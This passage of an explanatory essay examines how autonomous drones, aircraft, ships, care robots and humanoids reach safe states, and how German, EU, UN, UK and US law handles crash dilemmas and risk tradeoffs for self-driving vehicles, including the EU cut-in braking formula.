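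Some researchers want software to choose landing sites that nobody has prepared. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) reports 20 runs using a model that interprets both images and text. The drone landed safely in 15 runs, always on an open roof. It landed twice on cluttered roofs and twice on a highway. In the remaining run, the model mistook pipes for wildlife and rejected a clear roof to protect the birds, and the drone had to land when it ran out of attempts. Protecting animals was a reasonable aim, but the model had misread the scene. The researchers concluded that the system needs to treat roads as much riskier than equally flat roofs, which means it also needs weights.

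*A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework* (2026) adds context that a camera may miss. In one test question, the model must judge which of several sites are suitable for landing, given the time and a football match nearby. This context could keep a drone away from a car park that is about to fill with fans. The main drawbacks are the delay in getting an answer from a cloud model and the quality of the satellite images, which may be out of date.

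### An aircraft that lands itself

Garmin's Autoland, which is already in service, avoids much of this difficulty by landing only at airports. It takes over from a pilot who can no longer fly. According to The Air Current, a pilot or passenger can start it with one button, or it can start by itself, for example after a long automatic descent caused by low cabin pressure.

Garmin Autoland first landed a plane in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure shortly after leaving Aspen, Colorado. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* quotes the operator's chief executive as saying the system activated on its own. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system in control, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The system selected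 an airport near Denver, radioed air traffic control and landed the plane about half an hour after take-off.

According to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*, the system's radio messages reported "pilot incapacitation", but the operator later said neither pilot was incapacitated. The mistake did no apparent harm, and assuming incapacitation is sensible when a crew may be short of oxygen. But Tekaslan and Atkins point out that an emergency landing can delay departures and force arriving aircraft to wait or change course. The aircraft also stopped on the runway, where it would block other traffic much as a stranded taxi blocks a street.

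Autoland's handover works better than a car's last-second takeover request because the machine acts first and people can then overrule it. The pilots had time to put on masks, consider the situation and decide. The successful landing shows that a machine can handle an emergency without anyone programming it to choose between victims, though one landing can't show how often the system would fail.

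### Ships and the duty to rescue

Under international manoeuvring standards, a ship may need up to 15 times its length to stop with its engines in full reverse. For a 300-metre ship, that is 4.5 km, which would take about 19 minutes from 15 knots if the ship slowed at a steady rate. A ship that has lost its engines drifts with the wind and current. At one knot, it would travel 11 km in six hours. It can anchor only where the water is shallow enough.

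In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which covers autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code is only a guideline for now but could become mandatory as early as 2028, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026).

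Under the Code, if one system fails but the ship can still operate within its overall limits, the ship is in a "degraded state" and may carry on. If it can't stay within those limits, it should enter a "fallback state" that its designers defined in advance. If it can't enter that state, its contingency plans apply.

Each ship's official record lists its fallback states, what triggers them and what the ship then does. The Code doesn't prescribe these states, so a designer might have the ship anchor near a port, hold position in a busy strait and continue slowly in the open sea. The Code requires that, during a fallback, either someone can drop the anchor remotely or the ship can drop it itself.

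The Code is stricter in one respect than the usual definition of a minimal risk condition for cars. A ship's fallback state "should not result in an intolerable risk", so even the least dangerous option available is unacceptable if its risk is intolerable. But the Code defines intolerable risk only as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, so regulators and designers still have to decide how much risk is tolerable.

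The fallback response should also avoid harm to human life, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment, but the Code doesn't rank these. Suppose a tanker without power is drifting towards a reef, and the only place shallow enough to anchor is above a cable that supplies an island's electricity. Anchoring might cut the cable, but waiting might cause an oil spill. The designers could decide in advance that the ship should anchor, or leave the choice to the master, the person legally in command.

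The Code requires a human master at all times, though on a ship with nobody aboard the master may work from a control centre on land. Operators must have "ample time" and enough information to take over. This is far more realistic than a ten-second handover in a car, since operators of a ship at sea often have many minutes to respond. But they must also be ready to take over at any moment, so they still face Bainbridge's problem of staying alert while a machine does the work.

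Masters also have a duty to help people in distress at sea, and the Code doesn't exempt ships without crews. These ships need a rescue plan, equipment that survivors can use without a crew's help, a safe place for survivors to stay, and a way for them to talk to the control centre. Formosa and Ryan objected that a robot that merely avoids causing harm won't rescue a drowning person. Autonomous ships are real machines that may have to rescue people, but under the Code the master makes that decision and the ship must be able to carry it out.

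If a ship in a fallback state is the closest vessel to a lifeboat, restarting its engines might save the people in the lifeboat or put them in more danger. The Code has no specific rule for this case. A fixed rule to stay put would be wrong too often, and the master usually has time to ask the coastguard what other help is on the way.

### A patient who refuses medicine

Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who train machines on cases where ethicists agree, built one of the few care robots with an explicit ethical procedure. As they described in *Scientific American* in 2010, they programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to bring patients their medicine, remind them to take it and notify a doctor or nurse if they kept refusing.

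The procedure grew out of an earlier program that advised health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. The program scored each option on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. It learned a principle from four training cases, and that principle also matched ethicists' answers in the other 14 possible cases. Under the principle, a health worker should challenge a refusal only if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit.

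For each medicine, a doctor gives the robot five pieces of information:

- when the patient should take it
- the most harm that missing it could do
- how long that harm would take to develop
- the most good that taking it could do
- how long it would take to lose that benefit

The robot uses these to recalculate how far each option satisfies or violates the three duties as time passes. At first little is at stake, so respect for autonomy outweighs the other duties and the robot leaves the patient alone. Later a reminder becomes the better option. The robot calls for help only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit, and it never forces the patient to take anything.

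Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that a patient refuses a heart drug at noon. The doctor expects the harm to reach a maximum of 2 points after eight hours. If the harm grows steadily and the robot calls a nurse at 1 point, the robot will call at 4 pm. If the patient refuses a vitamin pill that does little good, and missing it does no harm, the robot never calls. This robot has hours to decide, whereas Winfield's robots had to choose again every half second.

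With fixed inputs, though, the procedure only sets a deadline for each medicine. The doctor could instead write "call the nurse at 4 pm" on the chart and set an alarm clock. The robot helps by applying one standard to every medicine, so the doctor doesn't have to work out dozens of deadlines. The moral judgement still lies in the doctor's estimates and in the level of harm that triggers a call. This fits Rosas' argument that a machine with a limited job can follow rules whose moral basis only people need to understand.

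None of the five inputs covers the patient's reasons. Someone might refuse a tablet because the last one caused a rash, and waiting until 4 pm to tell a nurse would then be a mistake. Another patient might understand the risks and not want the drug. For that patient, the call is an intrusion, though a small one, because the nurse can listen and accept the refusal. A simple improvement would be to have the robot call at once if the patient mentions a symptom or seems confused. That would catch more dangerous refusals but also cause more unnecessary calls, and nurses who get too many may start to ignore them.

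### When the emergency stop makes a robot fall

Factory machines usually have an emergency-stop button that either cuts the power at once or brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Both are normally safe for a robot arm bolted to the floor. But a two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting its power can make it collapse on the person who pressed the button.

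By a rough calculation, if the robot is 1.7 metres tall, loses power while leaning 5 degrees and falls like a rigid rod, it hits the floor about 1.2 seconds later with its head moving at 25 km/h. A real robot might buckle at the knees and land more softly, but either way nobody could summon help in time.

The existing safety standards weren't written for such machines. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around. Fraunhofer IPA (2025), a German manufacturing research institute, lists a standard for service robots as covering humanoids only outside industry. For now, according to *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* (2025), companies that use humanoid robots have to bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls.

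The proposal led to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which was at the committee-draft stage in June 2026. It would set safety requirements specifically for industrial robots that actively keep their balance, whether on legs, wheels or anything else. It wouldn't cover a humanoid helping someone at home.

One sensible design is for the robot to sit or kneel before its power goes off. This takes a second or two and requires working joints and balance software. Someone standing next to the robot is safer if it stays powered until it is down, but someone whose hand is caught in its elbow needs it to stop immediately. The robot can't determine from the button press which of them is in danger. Designers can reduce this conflict by stopping the arms at once while the legs lower the body, although stopping the arms suddenly may upset the robot's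 balance.

If the robot can't avoid falling, its software may be able to control which way it falls. In 2009, Seung-kook Yun, Ambarish Goswami and Yoshiaki Sakagami showed in simulation that a humanoid could step as it toppled to avoid hitting a person nearby. With people on both sides, this would be a crash dilemma lasting about a second. Keeping everyone further away than the robot is tall would prevent nearly all such cases. That is practical in a warehouse but not for a robot that helps someone out of bed, for which a wheeled base that stays upright without power may be best.

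| Machine | Available safe state | Time to call a person | Tradeoff that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Stopped, preferably out of traffic | None in a crash, often minutes after stopping | Passengers' safety or other road users' |
| Drone | On the ground at a clear site | Seconds after losing lift, minutes if only the link fails | People underneath or people further along |
| Aircraft with Autoland | Stopped on a runway | Often many minutes | A quick landing or less disruption to other aircraft |
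| Cargo ship | Defined for each ship, such as at anchor | Usually many minutes | The ship, the sea, other people's property or a rescue |
| Medicine robot | Standing still | Usually hours | The patient's choice or the patient's health |
| Two-legged robot | Sitting or kneeling with the power off | About a second | A person it might fall on or a person caught in its joints |

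## What the law requires a vehicle to do

Designers of all these machines have to decide how much weight to give each person's risk, unless lawmakers have already decided. For road vehicles, lawmakers have settled a few of these questions, mostly about emergencies, and left the rest to manufacturers. Germany was the first country to try to settle such questions by law.

### Where the German commission disagreed

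In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission that included lawyers and philosophers, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Some of the rules in its 2017 report are uncontroversial. A car must put people before animals and property, and it must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission also thought a real choice between one life and another depends so much on the circumstances that no program for it could be "ethically unquestionable".

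The members had more trouble deciding whether the number of victims should count. Their ninth rule prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though under it general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The rule also prohibits sacrificing people who play no part in creating traffic risks for the sake of those who do.

Part of the reasoning came from a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked planes. The court held that killing innocent people to save others treats them as mere instruments. But the commission thought cars were different because nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write the software. A rule that lowers everyone's risk equally is therefore in everyone's interest, including that of the people who eventually die under it.

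Suppose a car can't stop and has three people ahead of it and one to the side. Someone equally likely to be any of the four has a 75% chance of being hit if the car stays on course and a 25% chance if it swerves, so all four would have chosen a rule of swerving before they knew their positions. This works only if people share the risk equally. If the person at the side is usually a pedestrian on a pavement and the three ahead are usually in a vehicle, swerving moves danger onto people who walk a lot and drive little, and they would have good reason to reject the rule.

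The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others. It said that when several people are already in imminent danger, hitting as few of them as possible might be permissible, but its members disagreed about this too.

### The German act and its gap

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 turned some of these rules into law. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system has to give human life the highest priority. If every option would endanger someone's life, the system can't weight people by personal characteristics. Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims and the special protection for uninvolved people.

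A 2022 decree filled part of the gap by requiring that protecting people outside the car not rank below protecting people inside it. The decree was a response to a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

Neither text specifies whether a car should hit one person to avoid hitting five. Critics of the act point out that the car will do something in such a case, so parliament has left the decision to the manufacturer by not setting a rule. They argue that Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to protect life, that a state can't pass this duty to a company, and that the duty may favour protecting the larger group.

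Most German legal scholars think the constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids offsetting one life against another, and Iris Eisenberger takes the same view of Austrian law. The critics reply that programming a car hardly ever means choosing to kill someone, because the car compares chances of injury. They cite the 2002 Moscow theatre siege, in which the authorities used a potentially lethal gas against hostage-takers. The gas endangered the hostages too, but the European Court of Human Rights accepted its use because they had a real chance of surviving. The comparison is imperfect because the gas was meant to save the same people it put at risk, whereas a cyclist gains nothing when a taxi swerves towards them.

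The critics are right about who decides when the law is silent, but "protect the larger group" isn't yet specific enough for a planner to follow. One path might carry a 10% risk of hitting each of five people, and the other a 40% risk of hitting one. The second path has fewer expected victims (0.4 rather than 0.5), but it exposes one person to four times the risk that each of the five would face on the first. The critics accept that a law written for software has to contain numbers.

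### The EU's version

A year after the German act, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set similar conditions for approving fully automated vehicles across the EU.

| Choice | German commission, 2017 | German act and decree, 2021–22 | EU regulation, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or property | People first | Human life has the highest priority | Human life has the highest priority |
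| Young or old, man or woman | No distinction | No weighting | No weighting |
| Inside or outside the car | No sacrificing uninvolved people | People outside not ranked lower | People outside not ranked lower |
| One person or several | Disputed | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |

The EU's emergency rules closely fit the case of the taxi and the steel pipes, since they give a lost load as an example of a sudden obstacle. The vehicle must brake or steer to prevent any reasonably foreseeable collision, and it must minimise the risks to people inside and outside it. Under the EU rules, but not the German act, the vehicle's strategy "should" also take account of how vulnerable the road users involved are.

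This could clash with the ban on personal weighting. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die from the same impact, so a planner that fully accounted for vulnerability would have to consider age. The easiest way to reconcile the two rules is to define vulnerability by how someone travels. The EU's 2019 vehicle safety regulation, whose definitions apply here, counts pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as vulnerable road users, whatever their age. A planner can then protect a cyclist more than a van driver without considering who either of them is. The Munich planner's injury curves already treat vulnerability this way.

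The regulation takes some account of age, since it calls for manufacturers of cars that park themselves to pay special attention to avoiding children and prams. This is consistent with the ban on weighting people by personal characteristics if the ban applies only when a risk to someone's life is unavoidable, which is how the text introduces it. On that reading, a car could slow down for a child in a car park, but it couldn't swerve towards an adult to spare the child. The boundary is unclear, though, because almost every manoeuvre near people carries some unavoidable risk.

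The rule about people outside the car requires *w*, the weight on an injury to an outsider relative to an injury to the passenger, to be at least 1, because a lower value would rank outsiders below the passenger. It sets no upper limit. With the made-up risks in the taxi example, *w* = 1 sent the taxi on to the pavement and *w* = 6 made it brake gently in its lane. Both values satisfy this rule, so two compliant manufacturers could endanger different people. Ordinary traffic rules, which the regulation also requires a vehicle to obey, would count against driving on to the pavement.

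The number of people in danger isn't a personal characteristic, so the ban doesn't stop a car from counting them. The duty to minimise risks might even require counting them, if it means minimising everyone's combined risk. But it could also mean keeping each person's risk low.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, by the Commission's researchers (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), advises manufacturers and approval authorities on several parts of the regulation but gives no guidance on the emergency rules. An addendum (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives none either, though it quotes a requirement for manufacturers to analyse how the system decides on emergency manoeuvres. Manufacturers can keep this analysis confidential as long as the approval authority can inspect it. An official could therefore ask a company what value of *w* it had chosen, but the cyclist affected by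 that choice could not.

Lawmakers have regulated the rare choice between victims much more closely than routine driving. For routine driving, the regulation requires safe speeds and appropriate distances but doesn't say how a car should divide risk between road users. It suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation and lets manufacturers justify a different one. The imaginary Programs A and B, which each killed 20 people but differed in how many were cyclists, would score the same on that target. Program B would also pass a comparison with human drivers, because it killed 19 cyclists where conventional cars had killed 20.

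### When the car must avoid a crash

In one part of the regulation, lawmakers did put numbers on a tradeoff. It concerns other road users who cut in front of the car, and it depends on the time to collision, which is the gap between them divided by the speed at which it is closing. The car must avoid a crash if:

time to collision ≥ *v* ÷ (2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ* ÷ 2

Here *v* is the closing speed and *β* is the car's maximum braking, normally 6 metres per second squared. The car has *ρ* = 0.1 seconds to start braking and *τ* = 0.3 seconds to reach full force.

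The formula comes from the distance a car needs to brake. Braking itself takes *v*² ÷ (2*β*) metres. Before that, the car covers *v* × *ρ* metres while it reacts, and it covers roughly another *v* × *τ* ÷ 2 because the brakes work at half strength on average while the force builds up. Dividing the total distance by *v* gives the threshold as a time. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the threshold is 13.9 ÷ 12 + 0.1 + 0.15, or 1.41 seconds, which is a gap of about 19.5 metres.

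Timing starts when the other road user is more than 30 centimetres into the car's lane, and the rule applies only if they were visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. It applies in any weather, so a car that can't brake this hard on snow would have to avoid the crash some other way or stay off snowy roads.

Shuttles with standing or unbelted passengers have a different threshold when another vehicle cuts in:

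| Closing speed | Most vehicles | Standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 seconds | 0.74 seconds |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 seconds | 1.90 seconds |
| 50 km/h | 1.41 seconds | 3.05 seconds |

The formula assumes such a shuttle brakes at only 2.4 metres per second squared, presumably because harder braking would throw people to the floor. At 50 km/h, its duty to avoid the crash therefore begins at a gap of 42 metres instead of 19.5. But if a pedestrian or cyclist is in the way, the formula assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared, even with people standing. The lawmakers accepted a higher risk of hitting another vehicle to protect standing passengers, but not a higher risk of hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. This is an ethical tradeoff, and because the numbers are public, anyone can object to them.

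Below the threshold, the car may switch from avoiding the crash to making it less severe, but only if the manufacturer can show that this makes the occupants and other road users safer. The regulation gives the example of prioritising braking over another manoeuvre. Suppose a van cuts in one second ahead at a closing speed of 50 km/h. Braking would reduce the impact speed to about 30 km/h. Swerving might avoid the van but hit a motorcyclist in the next lane.

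The regulation doesn't specify whether the manufacturer has to show that everybody is safer or only that the total risk is lower. Braking can't pass the first test, because the people in the van would be better off if the car swerved. To apply the second, the manufacturer has to decide how to add up the risk to the people in the van and the risk to the motorcyclist.

Another requirement affects how fast the taxi may drive past parked cars. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting them. In the earlier example, where a child stepped out 12 metres ahead, the taxi slowed from 50 km/h to 33 km/h. That is a reduction of only 17 km/h, so it would fail. At an initial speed of 46 km/h it would pass, although it would still hit the child at 25 km/h. The regulation also calls for anticipatory driving around hidden pedestrians, which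 may mean going slower, but it doesn't specify a speed.

After a crash, the vehicle should aim to stop and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. Cruise's taxi did roughly that in San Francisco, when it stopped and then pulled over with a woman underneath it. The EU rule requires checks before the vehicle resumes normal operation, but it doesn't mention checking for people under the car before the manoeuvre. The vehicle's general duties to protect life would still count against dragging someone, but a specific instruction not to move would be much clearer.

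### What changed in 2026

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 but did not change the emergency provisions or the cut-in formula. The main change prepares for unlimited production of cars with automated valet parking, which the EU had previously limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year.

In return, these cars must meet a stricter standard, which is to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in their path. Their top speed is 30 km/h, and the manufacturer has to set a lower limit if the car park requires it. With the taxi's brakes and reaction time, a car needs 7.5 metres to stop from 30 km/h but only 1.4 metres from 10 km/h. A manufacturer can therefore get close to the standard by making the car drive very slowly. This delays the owner by a minute or so in a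 car park, but the same requirement on a motorway would bring traffic to a halt.

### The UN rules

The UN forum adopted two parallel texts in June 2026, and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how they differ. The UN Regulation, now No. 185, comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation, now No. 26, comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into law.

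Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. Under a United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July, member countries have six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. GlobalAutoRegs lists 28 January 2027 as the planned date for it to take effect.

Both texts rely mainly on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system and monitor its vehicles on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the texts depend more on these requirements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach lets regulators assess unforeseen designs, but two manufacturers can make different tradeoffs and both present a good safety case.

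Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes two requirements from the draft global regulation that bear on dilemmas. The system's driving must not cause a collision, and if a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. Neither requirement ranks one person's injury above another's, but the first favours staying in the lane. Whoever loaded the lorry probably caused the collision if the taxi hits the steel pipes, whereas the taxi's driving caused it if the taxi swerves into the cyclist. A manufacturer seeking approval would therefore have a good reason to program the taxi to hit the pipes.

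The older UN rules for lane-keeping systems similarly require a car to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another one, according to the text on the legal database Lexploria. Under these rules the car must swerve into an empty space, but they don't cover cases where every space has somebody in it.

Experts working on guidance for the new rules have had to decide what to conclude from a collision. GlobalAutoRegs reports one proposal to make manufacturers find the root cause of any collision during testing and correct whatever part their system played. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* summarises another, which would stop treating every collision as a failure to meet the rules, since a car can't always avoid someone who appears suddenly. Both proposals are sensible, but investigators looking for the cause of a collision may never consider whether the car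 could have spared one person by endangering another.

The guidance covers the trouble that stationary taxis cause in more detail. A vehicle must not disrupt traffic unreasonably, and it needs a strategy for following instructions from police and other road-safety officers, such as instructions to give way or move aside. That strategy can include using remote staff or letting the officer drive. The forum's experts have listed topics for the next phase, including remote assistance and data recording. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the list doesn't include crash dilemmas. The experts expect to finish final drafts of amendments by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

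### The UK, China and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. While the car drives itself, the Act protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way it drives and makes an authorised company answerable instead. The Act contains no rule for choosing between victims. The UN standard is close to the British one. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to the UK.

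According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's delegate told the UN working group in January 2026 that China's regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval first. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, asked for public comment on the UN draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), but Sidley thought the country almost certainly wouldn't copy the text into its own rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, is meant to replace the states' differing rules with a federal framework. Arizona, for example, requires a driverless car to obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if its system fails, but its law doesn't deal with dilemmas.

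Where the law does not specify how a vehicle should make ethical tradeoffs, competition between manufacturers may determine it. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, warned that buyers may prefer cars that put the buyer's safety first, so the market may not produce the best result for everyone. It suggested that governments might need to standardise the ethical choices in the software.

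### Does the law already have an answer?

Some engineers and lawyers think crash dilemmas need few new rules, because traffic law and the duty of care already resolve most of them. The duty of care requires drivers to take reasonable care not to injure anyone their actions could foreseeably harm, which includes everyone on or near the road. On this view, a car may not save its passenger by steering at somebody who has done nothing wrong. This is close to Lawlor's rule against swerving.

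This gives a clear answer for the taxi, which is to brake in its lane. It has no right to the cyclist's or the pedestrian's space, because the cyclist is in the correct lane and the pedestrian is on the pavement. It may brake hard because the motorcyclist behind should have left enough room to stop. The software doesn't need a value for *w* or an estimate of anyone's injuries, and other road users can predict what the taxi will do. Most participants in Meder and colleagues' survey also preferred a car to brake in its lane.

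The law gives less guidance when everyone has behaved properly. A car passing between a lorry and a cyclist may be able to move 10 centimetres either way without breaking any rule, and the duty of care doesn't specify how many centimetres are reasonable.

A deeper objection is that an engineer needs an instruction before the event, while courts judge a driver's actions afterwards. German criminal lawyers were discussing such dilemmas long before Foot. In 1915 Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can't stop in time and will kill someone whether the car goes straight on, left or right. Kohler asked whether the law could punish the driver for choosing one victim over another, and answered "certainly not". In 1951 Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway goods wagon away from a passenger train and kills three workers. Welzel thought the official wasn't culpable.

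An engineer can't base a design on either verdict, because excusing someone who acted in an emergency doesn't mean recommending that everyone do the same. The German ethics commission drew this distinction when it wrote that a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable.

Courts could develop clearer standards by ruling on one design after another, but they may wait a long time for suitable cases. If dilemmas occur once per billion miles, Waymo's driverless taxis had about a one-in-four chance of encountering at least one by June 2026. Meanwhile, every car in the fleet already has some response to a dilemma built in.

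The evidence may also be poor when a case reaches court. The EU regulation requires a vehicle to record when an emergency manoeuvre began, where it happened and, where appropriate, the reason. It doesn't require a record of the other manoeuvres the software considered or how it scored them. A court might learn that the taxi swerved without learning whether the software had detected the pedestrian. Regulators could require planning software that scores its options to save the scores from the last few seconds before a crash.

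Defenders of the duty of care can reply that regulators often turn a vague duty into a measurable one, as the EU did with its 1.41 seconds. Regulators could likewise forbid a car to leave its lane in an emergency unless the space beside it is clear. That would settle what the taxi should do about the cyclist, but they would still have to specify how likely it must be that the space is empty before a car may swerve. If they require near-certainty, some cars will hit a person ahead when they could have swerved safely, while a lower threshold will let some swerve into a person their sensors missed.
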